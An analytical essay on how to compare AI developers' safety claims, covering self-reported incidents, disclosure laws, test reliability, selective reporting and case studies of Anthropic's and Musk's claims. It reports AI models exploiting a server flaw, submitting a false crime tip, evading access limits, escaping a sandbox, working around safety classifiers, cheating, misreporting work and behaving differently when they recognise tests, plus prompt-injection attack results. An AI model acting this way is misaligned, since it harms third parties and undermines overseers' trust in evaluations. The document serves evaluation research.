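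Even the lower bounds assume that companies tell the truth and that their documented practices work. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. They also gave full marks for watermarking images and audio to companies that produce neither. If an observer suspected that one of A's six good practices was documented but not followed, A's range would become 5 to 8.

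### Why a developer that reports its own incidents can look worse

In October 2026 Anthropic published a list of things that its Claude models had done during tests and internal use without anyone intending them to. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
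- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and said it published them to be transparent about its models' behaviour. It left out the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can do little to check its judgement.

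Anthropic's disclosure drew unflattering coverage, including Engadget's headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had also submitted a form with a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). A rival whose models had done the same things would have avoided such headlines if it had not looked for the incidents or had not disclosed them.

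The number of incidents that a developer publishes depends on three things:

published incidents = actual incidents × share it finds × share of those it publishes

Suppose developer A's models cause 10 incidents. A finds 80% of them and publishes all 8. Developer B's models cause 30, but B finds only 30% of them and publishes a third of those, or 3. A appears to have almost three times as many incidents as B, although it actually has a third as many. Dividing the published counts by the number of users would not correct this.

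Anthropic's own searches show how much the second factor can vary. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It then discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. Anthropic would have reported three incidents if it had stopped after the first search, and none if it had never searched.

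Incident databases can pass this bias on. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records events that Anthropic had disclosed itself. Comparing developers by their number of entries would therefore penalise Anthropic for some of its candour. The agent index has a similar pattern. Claude Code, the agent with the most complete safety information, is one of eight agents with known security incidents or concerns. Moonshot AI's agent, which had information in only one of its eight safety entries, is not among those eight agents.

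A developer can also attract criticism by explaining its procedures. OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index to disclose the timing of its outside testing relative to its internal use of new models. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before such use. None of the other eight companies got that recommendation, although some may do the same or worse.

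Companies can also earn credit for disclosing incidents. The Future of Life Institute has one indicator for reporting serious incidents to governments and another for publicly reported incidents and how companies respond to them. A report like Anthropic's could therefore raise a company's grade for information sharing and lower its grade for current harms. Because reviewers choose their own weights, outsiders can't predict which effect will be larger.

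Anthropic's reports are good evidence that it searches for incidents and publishes some of the results, but weak evidence about whether its models cause more or fewer incidents than those of companies that publish less. To compare developers, an observer could count only the incidents that outsiders discovered, since these don't depend on the developer's honesty. Alternatively, one investigator could search every developer's records in the same way. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate its more serious incidents, with wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Running the same investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would make the results comparable.

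### What disclosure laws require

Developers are no longer entirely free to withhold information. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

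| Rules | What large developers must publish | What they must send only to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its catastrophic risks | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
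| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents |

These rules make some comparisons easier. A large developer in California must publish a framework, so observers will more often have two documents to compare. The promises in these frameworks also carry more weight, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. xAI faced no such penalty over Grok 4 in 2025. But SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

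Fining companies for breaking their own rules could also encourage them to write vaguer ones. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to pause if its model passes a specific score than a promise to take "appropriate" action. If the more careful company also writes more specific rules, it takes on more legal risk than its rival.

The laws help officials more than they help the public. Incident reports would be the most useful evidence for correcting the bias against candid developers, but California keeps them confidential. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary without company names, so readers will learn how many incidents the industry reported but not which companies reported them. A company that illegally fails to report incidents will still look better than one that complies, at least until it is caught.

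Internal use is likely to remain the hardest practice to compare. Developers increasingly use their strongest models to do AI research before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. California requires summaries of the resulting risks, and the EU code requires a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use developers must provide or make public. A regulator could therefore receive ten pages of figures from one company and a single paragraph from another.

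One proposal is a standard set of questions for developers, such as how long their models typically work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get its models to fool their monitors. Some answers could go only to regulators or trusted outsiders, to protect trade secrets. If one company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes and another reported 40%, observers could measure the gap between their practices. Someone would still need to check the figures, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits that could eventually do some of that checking.

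## Correcting the measured gap for noise and selection

Whether an observer compares models or practices, the developer that comes first probably owes its lead partly to luck. Random errors raise some scores and lower others, and a developer whose score they raise is more likely to come first. On the next test, its luck will usually be no better than anyone else's, so its lead will usually shrink even if no model has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

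An observer can estimate how much of a measured lead is real:

expected true lead = average lead + reliability × (measured lead − average lead)

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured leads that reflects real differences. If the average lead is zero and the reliability is 0.6, a developer with a measured lead of 20 points has an expected true lead of 12, and the other 8 points are probably due to luck.

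The formula treats each measured lead as a true lead plus an unrelated error, so that

reliability = variance of true leads / (variance of true leads + variance of errors)

For example, if true leads have a standard deviation of 10 points and errors have one of 8.2, the ratio is 100 / (100 + 67), or 0.6. The corrected lead of 12 points is still uncertain. If true leads and errors are both normally distributed, the true lead has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.6), or 6.3 points, around that estimate, and its 95% range is about 0 to 24 points.

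The average lead between two developers picked at random is zero, because one developer's lead is the other's deficit. If a developer has led by 10 points on average over several generations, its measured lead of 20 points shrinks to 16 instead of 12. The observer should choose which average to use before seeing the new result, because the choice changes the estimate by 4 points.

The correction also raises estimates of overplacement for developers that measure ahead of their rivals and lowers them for developers that measure behind. The developer in the earlier example believed it led by 20 points, but its measured lead was 8. With a reliability of 0.6 and an average gap of zero, its expected true lead is 4.8 points, so its estimated overplacement rises from 12 points to 15.2. If another developer believes it is level with its rivals but measures 10 points behind, the same correction gives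 an expected true deficit of 6 points, so its estimated overplacement falls from 10 points to 6.

### Estimating reliability

The simplest way to estimate reliability is to run the same test twice on the same models and correlate the two sets of scores. This accounts for chance variation in the models' answers, but not in the tester's choice of questions.

To capture both, the observer can split the questions at random into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation r upwards:

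reliability of the whole test = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.43 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.6. The gap between two models' scores is as reliable as the scores themselves if the errors in the scores are independent.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applied both methods to a questionnaire about models' traits, such as deference and boldness. The split-half figures ranged from 0.927 to 0.995, and the correlations between runs were at least 0.965. But the models' descriptions of themselves still didn't match their behaviour, so even an extremely reliable test can measure the wrong thing. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), many measurements of language models under realistic conditions fall well below the reliability of 0.7 to 0.9 that psychologists commonly look for.

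An observer who has only one set of published scores can subtract the noise expected from the number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute's cheating rates for five models have a variance of 6.54 squared percentage points. With 475 independent runs per model, chance alone would produce a variance of about 2.05. The reliability is therefore about 1 − 2.05 / 6.54, or 0.69. Multiplying Mythos Preview's measured lead of 6.3 points over GPT-5.4 by this reliability reduces it to 4.3. With only five models, though, the reliability could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.96, so the 4.3 is a rough estimate.

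Reliability also depends on which models the observer compares. Suppose a test's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Across the whole industry, where true scores might have a standard deviation of 12, the test's reliability is 144 / (144 + 16), or 0.9. Among four leading developers whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3, it is 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36. A tester could therefore truthfully report a reliability of 0.9 even though the test can barely rank the leading developers, which are the companies most likely to claim that they are the safest.

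### Reporting the best of many results

The correction assumes that the observer sees a typical result. A developer that runs several tests and publishes only the most favourable result breaks this assumption. Suppose a developer has no real lead and runs ten independent tests, each of which measures its lead with an error of 5 points (one standard deviation). The average of the ten results will be close to zero, but the best of them will show a lead of about 7.7 points on average.

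| Independent tests run | Expected lead on the best one, with no real lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 11.2 |

The first few tests add most of the inflation. The inflation is smaller if the tests' errors are correlated, as they would be if several tests shared questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten tests shows a lead of about 5.4.

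Applying the reliability correction afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because at a reliability of 0.6 it would only reduce the 7.7 points to 4.6, when the real lead is zero. If the observer knows that the developer ran ten similar tests, they can first subtract 7.7 from the published lead. It is better to get all ten results and average them, which cuts the error from 5 points to 1.6. An observer who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can do neither, and should look for a new test that the developer didn't choose.

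Choosing which subjects, rivals, set-ups or versions of its own model to report can inflate a developer's lead in the same way as hiding a whole test.

### How common selective reporting is

The best-documented case concerns ability rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people see two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 models and about 2 million of these contests, and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about two standard deviations of noise above their true level.

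Trying many versions is reasonable if the company then releases the best one, but Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed the public could use the version on the leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose that it also tested private versions for the study. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

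According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the leaderboard data because it comes from a senior insider.

Evidence about the rest of the industry is more ambiguous. According to *GardenBench* (2026), model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked which of 56 benchmarks appeared in 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. BBQ, a test of social bias, appeared in only three: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study doesn't list BBQ for OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. None of the 11 releases assessed bias with more than two measures.

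A missing score has several possible explanations. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers no longer reported scores on two older ability tests for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Leading models had nearly reached the maximum on these tests, so the scores were no longer informative. According to the study, developers may also omit a test because of its cost or to improve their image. Treating every missing score as a hidden failure will therefore be unfair to some developers.

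*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for the effect of selection across many models and found no clear sign of it. It estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once and once from benchmarks they had never reported. If developers were optimising for the first group or choosing flattering scores from it, their models should look better on that group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, the comparison would miss a developer that reports a benchmark only when its model does well, because a single report is enough to put the benchmark in the first group.

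I conclude that developers have a lot of freedom to choose which results to report and that at least one has used it, but I don't conclude that every published lead is inflated by a standard amount. There is even less evidence about selection among safety tests, where developers probably have more freedom because they agree less about which tests to report.

### Why the least safe developers can look the most deluded

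An observer with claims and test results for several developers might plot each one's overplacement against its measured safety. The graph will nearly always show more overplacement among developers with lower measured safety.

Overplacement is the believed gap minus the measured gap, so the measured gap is on both axes. It follows that

slope of overplacement = slope of beliefs on measured gaps − 1

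Suppose five developers all believe they lead by 10 points, and a test puts them at −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 points relative to their rivals. Their overplacement is 30, 20, 10, 0 and −10, which falls by one point for every extra point of measured safety. The slope is −1 because the beliefs are unrelated to measured safety. The slope would still be −1 if all five were equally safe and every difference between their scores were noise. All five would then overplace themselves by 10 points, but the one with the lowest score would appear to do so by 30. The same happens if the observer uses public claims instead of beliefs.

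The graph can slope downwards even when every developer is right. Suppose each one knows its true gap exactly and the test has a reliability of 0.6. Because part of the measured gap is noise, beliefs rise by an average of only 0.6 points for each extra point of measured gap. Overplacement therefore falls by 0.4 points. Developers with bad luck on the test seem to overplace themselves, and those with good luck seem too modest.

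The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) goes too far in arguing that an arithmetical artifact of this kind produces the entire Dunning–Kruger effect, which it says "has nothing to do with human psychology". If the test is accurate and every developer claims a 10-point lead, the least safe developer is the most mistaken. But the graph doesn't show that this developer is worse at judging itself, because the safest developer makes the same claim, also without looking at the evidence.

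Measures that share a term can also mislead when data are averaged. Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 people's estimates of their own and others' scores. Overestimation and overplacement (without the correction for actual differences) both contain a person's estimate of their own score. The two measures correlated at +0.25 across all 5,000 people, but at −0.98 after the researchers averaged the estimates of everyone with the same true score. Averaging developers into groups before looking for a pattern could similarly reverse the result.

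### The dispute over Kruger and Dunning's study

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than two decades. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of skills such as logical reasoning overrated themselves most. In one study, the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. The top quarter underrated themselves, though by less. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing a task well and judging one's own work take the same skills, so people who lack them can't see their own mistakes. If the same were true of AI developers, the least safe ones would be the least able to notice problems with their own safety.

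Kruger and Dunning used the same test score to rank people and to calculate the errors in their self-estimates. McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double dipping" in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an article for the British Psychological Society's magazine. Someone with bad luck on the test ends up in a lower group and also seems to have overestimated themselves more.

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Krueger and Mueller repeated the study and found that none of the several variables they tested explained the pattern in the way Kruger and Dunning had proposed. They attributed the pattern to regression to the mean combined with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average. When they statistically removed either one, low scorers' errors were no longer larger than high scorers'. Kruger and Dunning reanalyzed their original data and argued that regression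 did not adequately explain the pattern. In 2008 a group that included both of them corrected for measurement error, added studies in more realistic settings and again preferred the original explanation.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) varied task difficulty across 12 tasks in three studies. On moderately difficult tasks, the best and worst performers judged their rank about equally well. On harder ones, the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled people are better at judging their own rank. Burson and colleagues suggested that everyone's estimate is noisy and drifts towards a common guess, which is higher when a task feels easy. If everyone guesses the 65th percentile, someone at the 10th is off by 55 points and someone at the 90th by 25. If a hard task lowers the common guess to the 35th, the person at the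 10th is off by 25 points and the person at the 90th by 55.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tried to avoid the shared axis. They plotted 929 people's ratings of their own intelligence against their measured intelligence and fitted a straight line. If less intelligent people had less insight, their ratings should scatter more widely around the line, or the points should follow a curve. Gignac and Zajenkowski found neither pattern, and the correlation between intelligence and the size of the scatter was −0.05.

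Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted the ratings to IQ scores. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes, and the researchers turned box 20 into an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Someone who ticks box 20 probably means they are around the 80th percentile, which is an IQ of about 112. Hiller argued that the conversion shrank errors at the bottom of the scale and inflated them at the top, which would hide the effect. But Hiller didn't reanalyse the data, and acknowledged not having tested what participants meant by their answers.

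Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, largely avoided this problem by showing 281 people a graph of how IQ is distributed and asking them to place themselves on it. Using the traditional analysis, they found the Dunning–Kruger effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. Using Gignac and Zajenkowski's methods, they found some support for it only in verbal intelligence, which also had the least reliable test (0.65). Most participants were university students, so few had low scores.

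A very low or very high score also limits how far someone can misjudge it in one direction. Someone who scores 2 out of 100 can overestimate by 98 points but underestimate by only 2. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) bases its explanation on such limits. Likewise, a developer whose model refuses 98% of dangerous requests can overestimate that rate by at most 2 points.

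#### What survives

The two most informative studies have compatible results, though they seem to disagree. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated two of the original Dunning–Kruger studies with 3,515 people on grammar and 3,543 on logic. They compared two models in which people estimate their scores by combining what they expected beforehand with their sense of which answers were right. In the first model, everyone is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, while in the second, low scorers are worse at it.

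The second model fitted better in both studies, by more than chance would explain. Its best fit for grammar implies that someone who gets everything wrong misjudges 45% of their own answers, compared with 35% for someone who gets everything right. For logic, the figures are 50% and 35%. But letting insight vary with skill reduced the model's total squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. The first model, in which low scorers have no special lack of insight, already reproduced most of the pattern.

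In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) avoided using the same scores to measure both skill and error. They gave 151 people 48 puzzles to measure their skill, then had them estimate their performance on 90 similar ones. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.75. The Dunning–Kruger pattern remained, with a correlation between skill and error of −0.57 when people estimated their rank and −0.43 when they estimated their score.

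Participants also rated their confidence after each of the 90 puzzles. Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Jansen and colleagues had also concluded. But they were less confident than good performers, and they made equally good use of the information they had. McIntosh and colleagues found that differences in performance produced nearly all of the −0.57, while differences in insight had a weak effect in the opposite direction.

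So low performers do overrate themselves more, and not only because of noise in the test. The popular explanation, that incompetence makes people arrogant, has much less support. Defenders of the effect still deny that it is merely a statistical artefact. A reply in The Psychologist cites a 2021 study in which the people worst at spotting false news showed little awareness of this and were the most willing to spread it. I expect the least safe developers to overplace themselves most, simply because few companies will say that they are behind. I would not infer from this that they understand their own models less well than safer companies do.

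### Sorting with one test and measuring with another

An observer can avoid the trap in the same way as McIntosh and colleagues, by sorting developers with one test and calculating their overplacement with another. If the errors in the two tests are independent, bad luck on the first no longer makes a developer look deluded on the second. The slope becomes

slope of overplacement = slope of beliefs on first test − reliability of first test

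The table compares the two methods when the reliability is 0.6.

| Developers' beliefs | Slope with one test | Slope with two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Match their true gaps exactly | −0.4 | 0 |
| Rise half as fast as their true gaps | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Are the same whatever their true gaps | −1 | −0.6 |

With two tests, accurate developers no longer look biased. Dividing the slope by the reliability gives the change in overplacement per unit of true safety, which is 0, −0.5 and −1 for the three rows. The −1 in the last row is now a real effect, because the less safe those developers are, the more they overrate themselves.

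Running the same test again also corrects for selection. If a developer publishes the best of ten results and has no real lead, its lead on the second run will average zero instead of 7.7 points. The observer doesn't need to know how many tests the developer discarded.

The remedy can't make up for a shortage of developers. With nine, as in the Future of Life Institute's index, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation of −0.57 among nine developers, the same size as McIntosh and colleagues found, would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to 0.15. An observer would need about 22 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Including older generations of models adds data points, but a company's successive models share staff, methods and beliefs, so three generations from nine companies provide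 less information than 27 separate developers would.

Using two tests also doesn't correct for noise in the beliefs. McIntosh and colleagues point out that uncertain self-estimates still tend towards a middling value, as the beliefs in Moore and Healy's model do. Developers that reasoned well from poor information could therefore produce a downward slope.

A bias that both tests share is harder to notice. Suppose two tests use the same AI judge, which wrongly marks developer A's polite refusals as failures and lowers A's score by 10 points on each test. A is level with its rivals and believes so. The first test puts A near the bottom, and the second makes A appear to overplace itself by 10 points. Because the tests agree with each other, the observer will also overestimate their reliability and shrink the false gap too little. Splitting one test in half has the same weakness, because both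 halves have the same author and judge. Tests with different questions, judges and authors are less likely to share a bias. But before sorting developers by Gray Swan's results and measuring them with the index of its partner Artificial Analysis, an observer should check whether both define a safe answer the same way.

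## Two claims assessed from start to finish

Anthropic ranked first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, and xAI ranked seventh. An observer who judged by reputation would be lenient with Anthropic and harsh with xAI, so one claim from each should go through the same steps in the same order.

Anthropic made its claim in November 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. xAI's claim comes from Elon Musk, who compared Grok with ChatGPT in a video deposition in September 2025. A court released the transcript in February 2026, according to Particle.news' *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides*. Musk's wording in the table comes from TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'*.

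| Field | Anthropic's claim | Musk's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "likely the best-aligned frontier model in the AI industry to date" | "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT" |
| What is compared | A model | Two chatbots as the public uses them |
| Rivals | Every developer's frontier models | ChatGPT only |
| Kind of safety | Alignment, including not deceiving users or helping with misuse | Suicides that a chatbot caused |
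| Version and date | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | All versions up to September 2025 |
| Evidence | Anthropic's own comparison with rivals' models | Lawsuits against OpenAI, and no known case against xAI |
| Who and where | Anthropic, in a system card | Musk, under oath, while suing OpenAI |

### What Anthropic believes

Anthropic's wording has changed since 2025. In June 2026 it dropped the "likely" and wrote that Claude Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". A month later it claimed only that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic had tested. In the summary of its September alignment assessment, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 only with earlier Claude models and reported a slight regression from Opus 5. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November, so the comparisons from 2025 and June 2026 don't cover them.

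The claim is about a single model, but customers may get a combination of models. Fable 5.1 sends some risky requests to older Claude models. Anthropic found this combination slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

Anthropic probably believes what it wrote. In 2025 it acknowledged that it could be wrong, and it has since published several results that make its models look worse. Before publishing the September card, it also gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked it to check the draft alignment section against what staff were saying. The model called the draft "accurate and unusually candid", though it listed a few omissions. A review by Anthropic's own model, at Anthropic's request, is weak evidence, and the September summary didn't repeat the claim about rivals. But the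 review gives no sign that staff privately think much less of Claude than the company says in public.

Anthropic claimed first place without saying how far ahead it thought it was. If "likely" meant 70%, Anthropic thought there was a 30% chance that some rival was ahead.

Anthropic tested its rivals' models as well as its own, so missing information should cause little overplacement here. In summer 2026 Anthropic also ran simulations of misbehaving agents on models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3.

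### Anthropic's comparison with its rivals

Anthropic's evidence in 2025 came from Petri, an open-source tool it built. One AI model acts as an auditor, inventing users, tools and situations that might draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as auditors and ran the same 362 investigations on each model under test. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 then scored every conversation, and Anthropic averaged the three scores.

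Anthropic reported five measures: concerning behaviour in general, cooperation with misuse, deception of the user, sycophancy, and speculation about being in a test. It found that a preview version of Opus 4.5 "consistently led the field" on the safety measures, and that generally only two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, came close. It charted the scores but gave no figures in the text.

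The same card describes a larger audit, with about 1,800 investigations per model. Opus 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was over 60% lower than Opus 4.1's. The audit doesn't support a claim about rivals, because Anthropic designed it for Claude models and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the only judge.

The June comparison was more independent. Meridian Labs, a non-profit that now maintains Petri, ran version 3.0 with the UK AI Security Institute, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as auditors. Anthropic reported a sixth measure, encouragement of users' delusions. But Anthropic designed the original tool, and any developer could have trained its models on the scenarios because they are public.

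### Correcting Anthropic's lead

Using judges from three developers reduces the effect of favouritism. Suppose each judge scores its own developer's models 0.6 points too high on a ten-point scale. After averaging, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gain 0.2 points, so comparisons among those three stay fair. A model from xAI or DeepSeek gains nothing, so it scores 0.2 points lower relative to Claude than it should.

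Anthropic's Claude-only audits have less protection against assumptions that evaluators share. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, warns that evaluators drawn largely from one model family may agree because of such assumptions. The critique adds that this makes some of Anthropic's verdicts more confident than its methods justify, but doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

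Models' ability to recognise tests was a small problem for the 2025 comparison but could be a large one now. Opus 4.5 speculated about being tested in fewer than 5% of its Petri conversations, somewhat more often than rivals' models did. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so its true failure rate is the measured rate divided by the share of tests it doesn't recognise. If a model recognises 5% of tests, a measured failure rate of 4% could mean a true rate of 4.2%. At the 43% that cheema reported for Mythos 5.2, the same measured rate could mean a true rate of 7%, enough to erase a lead of less than 3 points over a rival that never recognised tests. The 5% figure counts only speculation that Opus 4.5 put into words, but Anthropic also studied the model's internal workings and concluded that it would behave only slightly worse if it were much less aware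 of tests.

Chance is a less serious worry, because if individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, the average of 362 scores would have a margin of error of about 0.2. Three Claude models finished close together at the top, so we can be more confident that some Claude model led than that Opus 4.5 did. However, the margin covers only Petri's scenarios, and different scenarios could give a different order.

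In tests of prompt injection, a stronger attacker can reverse which model looks safer. In coding tasks, with Anthropic's extra layer of protection switched off, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded 2.68% of the time against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, which succeeded 90.93% of the time against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. The order reversed partly because Opus 4.8 was answering most of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. If a stronger attacker can reverse the order of two Claude models, it might also reverse the order of Claude and a rival.

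#### Outside results and incidents

In outside tests, Claude does better than its rivals on some kinds of behaviour and worse on others. In the UK institute's test of cheating on cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's models cheated 4.2 points less often than OpenAI's on average. Adjusting for the rough reliability of 0.69 estimated earlier reduces the lead to about 2.9 points, with a 95% range of about 1 to 5. But on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, which covers newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 3.3 points better than Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Given the interval around Opus 5.5's score, its deficit could be from almost nothing to about 7 points.

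A low cheating rate can also miss other faults. peralice at first thought the few Fable 5.2 runs marked as cheating were grader errors. A closer look showed that the model had misreported its work, describing solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code.

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was the best-aligned at the time, and contrasted its 150-page card with Google's brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro. This is an informed opinion, but it doesn't count as a second measurement because Mowshowitz was reviewing Anthropic's own evidence.

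Incidents Anthropic has disclosed raise doubts about what its tests can find. An outside partner noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then discovered that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called more aligned than its rivals' models. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit does little testing of very long tasks or of several agents working together. Petri works in a similar way, so a model that outscores its rivals on Petri may not be safer than they are in those situations.

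Anthropic also reported that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, or doing something similar, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A rate is more useful than a count, which can rise just because people use the model more. However, an observer would need the same figure from a rival to know whether this one is good. Even at this rate, there could be up to 100,000 cases in a billion completions.

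Finally, the best-aligned model may not be the safest one. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called that model its best-aligned "by a significant margin" and also the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". Both statements can be true. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much damage each time, expected damage rises by half.

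### The verdict on Anthropic's claim

The verdict is "undetermined", leaning towards a real advantage for the models of late 2025 and mid-2026. Anthropic ran the 2025 comparison with its own tool, and a lead on a developer's own test isn't enough for a firmer verdict, whether the developer is Anthropic or OpenAI. The June comparison is stronger because outsiders ran it, but six measures can't establish that a model is better aligned in general. Anthropic therefore claimed more in June, without hedging, than its evidence supported.

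For the models available in December 2026, the evidence favours neither conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's newest models remained low, but that judgement covers only Claude. We also can't tell how much Anthropic overplaced itself, if at all, because it never stated how large it thought its lead was.

Anthropic could reply that it hedged the original claim, used rivals' models as two of its three judges, and admitted that Opus 4.5 speculated more often than other developers' models about being tested. It could also correctly point out that Astra came out too late to refute a claim from November 2025. Anthropic would still need new evidence to make the claim again.

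A new Petri comparison of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and a Gemini 4 model could change the verdict if outsiders ran it with private scenarios and judges from a developer that wasn't competing. The verdict would become "real advantage" if Claude led by more than the margin of error and still led when the testers told every model the purpose of the test. It would become "no advantage" if Claude clearly trailed. To find out whether Anthropic exaggerates its lead, the testers would also need Anthropic's forecast of the scores.

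### What Musk believes

Musk made the comparison while answering questions about a March 2023 open letter he had signed, which called for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Nobody can check the part about Grok if it is taken literally, because that would require knowing the cause of every suicide among its users. A fairer reading is that no publicly known case linked Grok to a suicide.

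Musk hedged the ChatGPT half of his claim with "apparently". OpenAI was facing several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT's responses had contributed to severe distress and in some cases suicide, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety*. When the transcript came out, Particle.news noted that nobody had proved these allegations in court.

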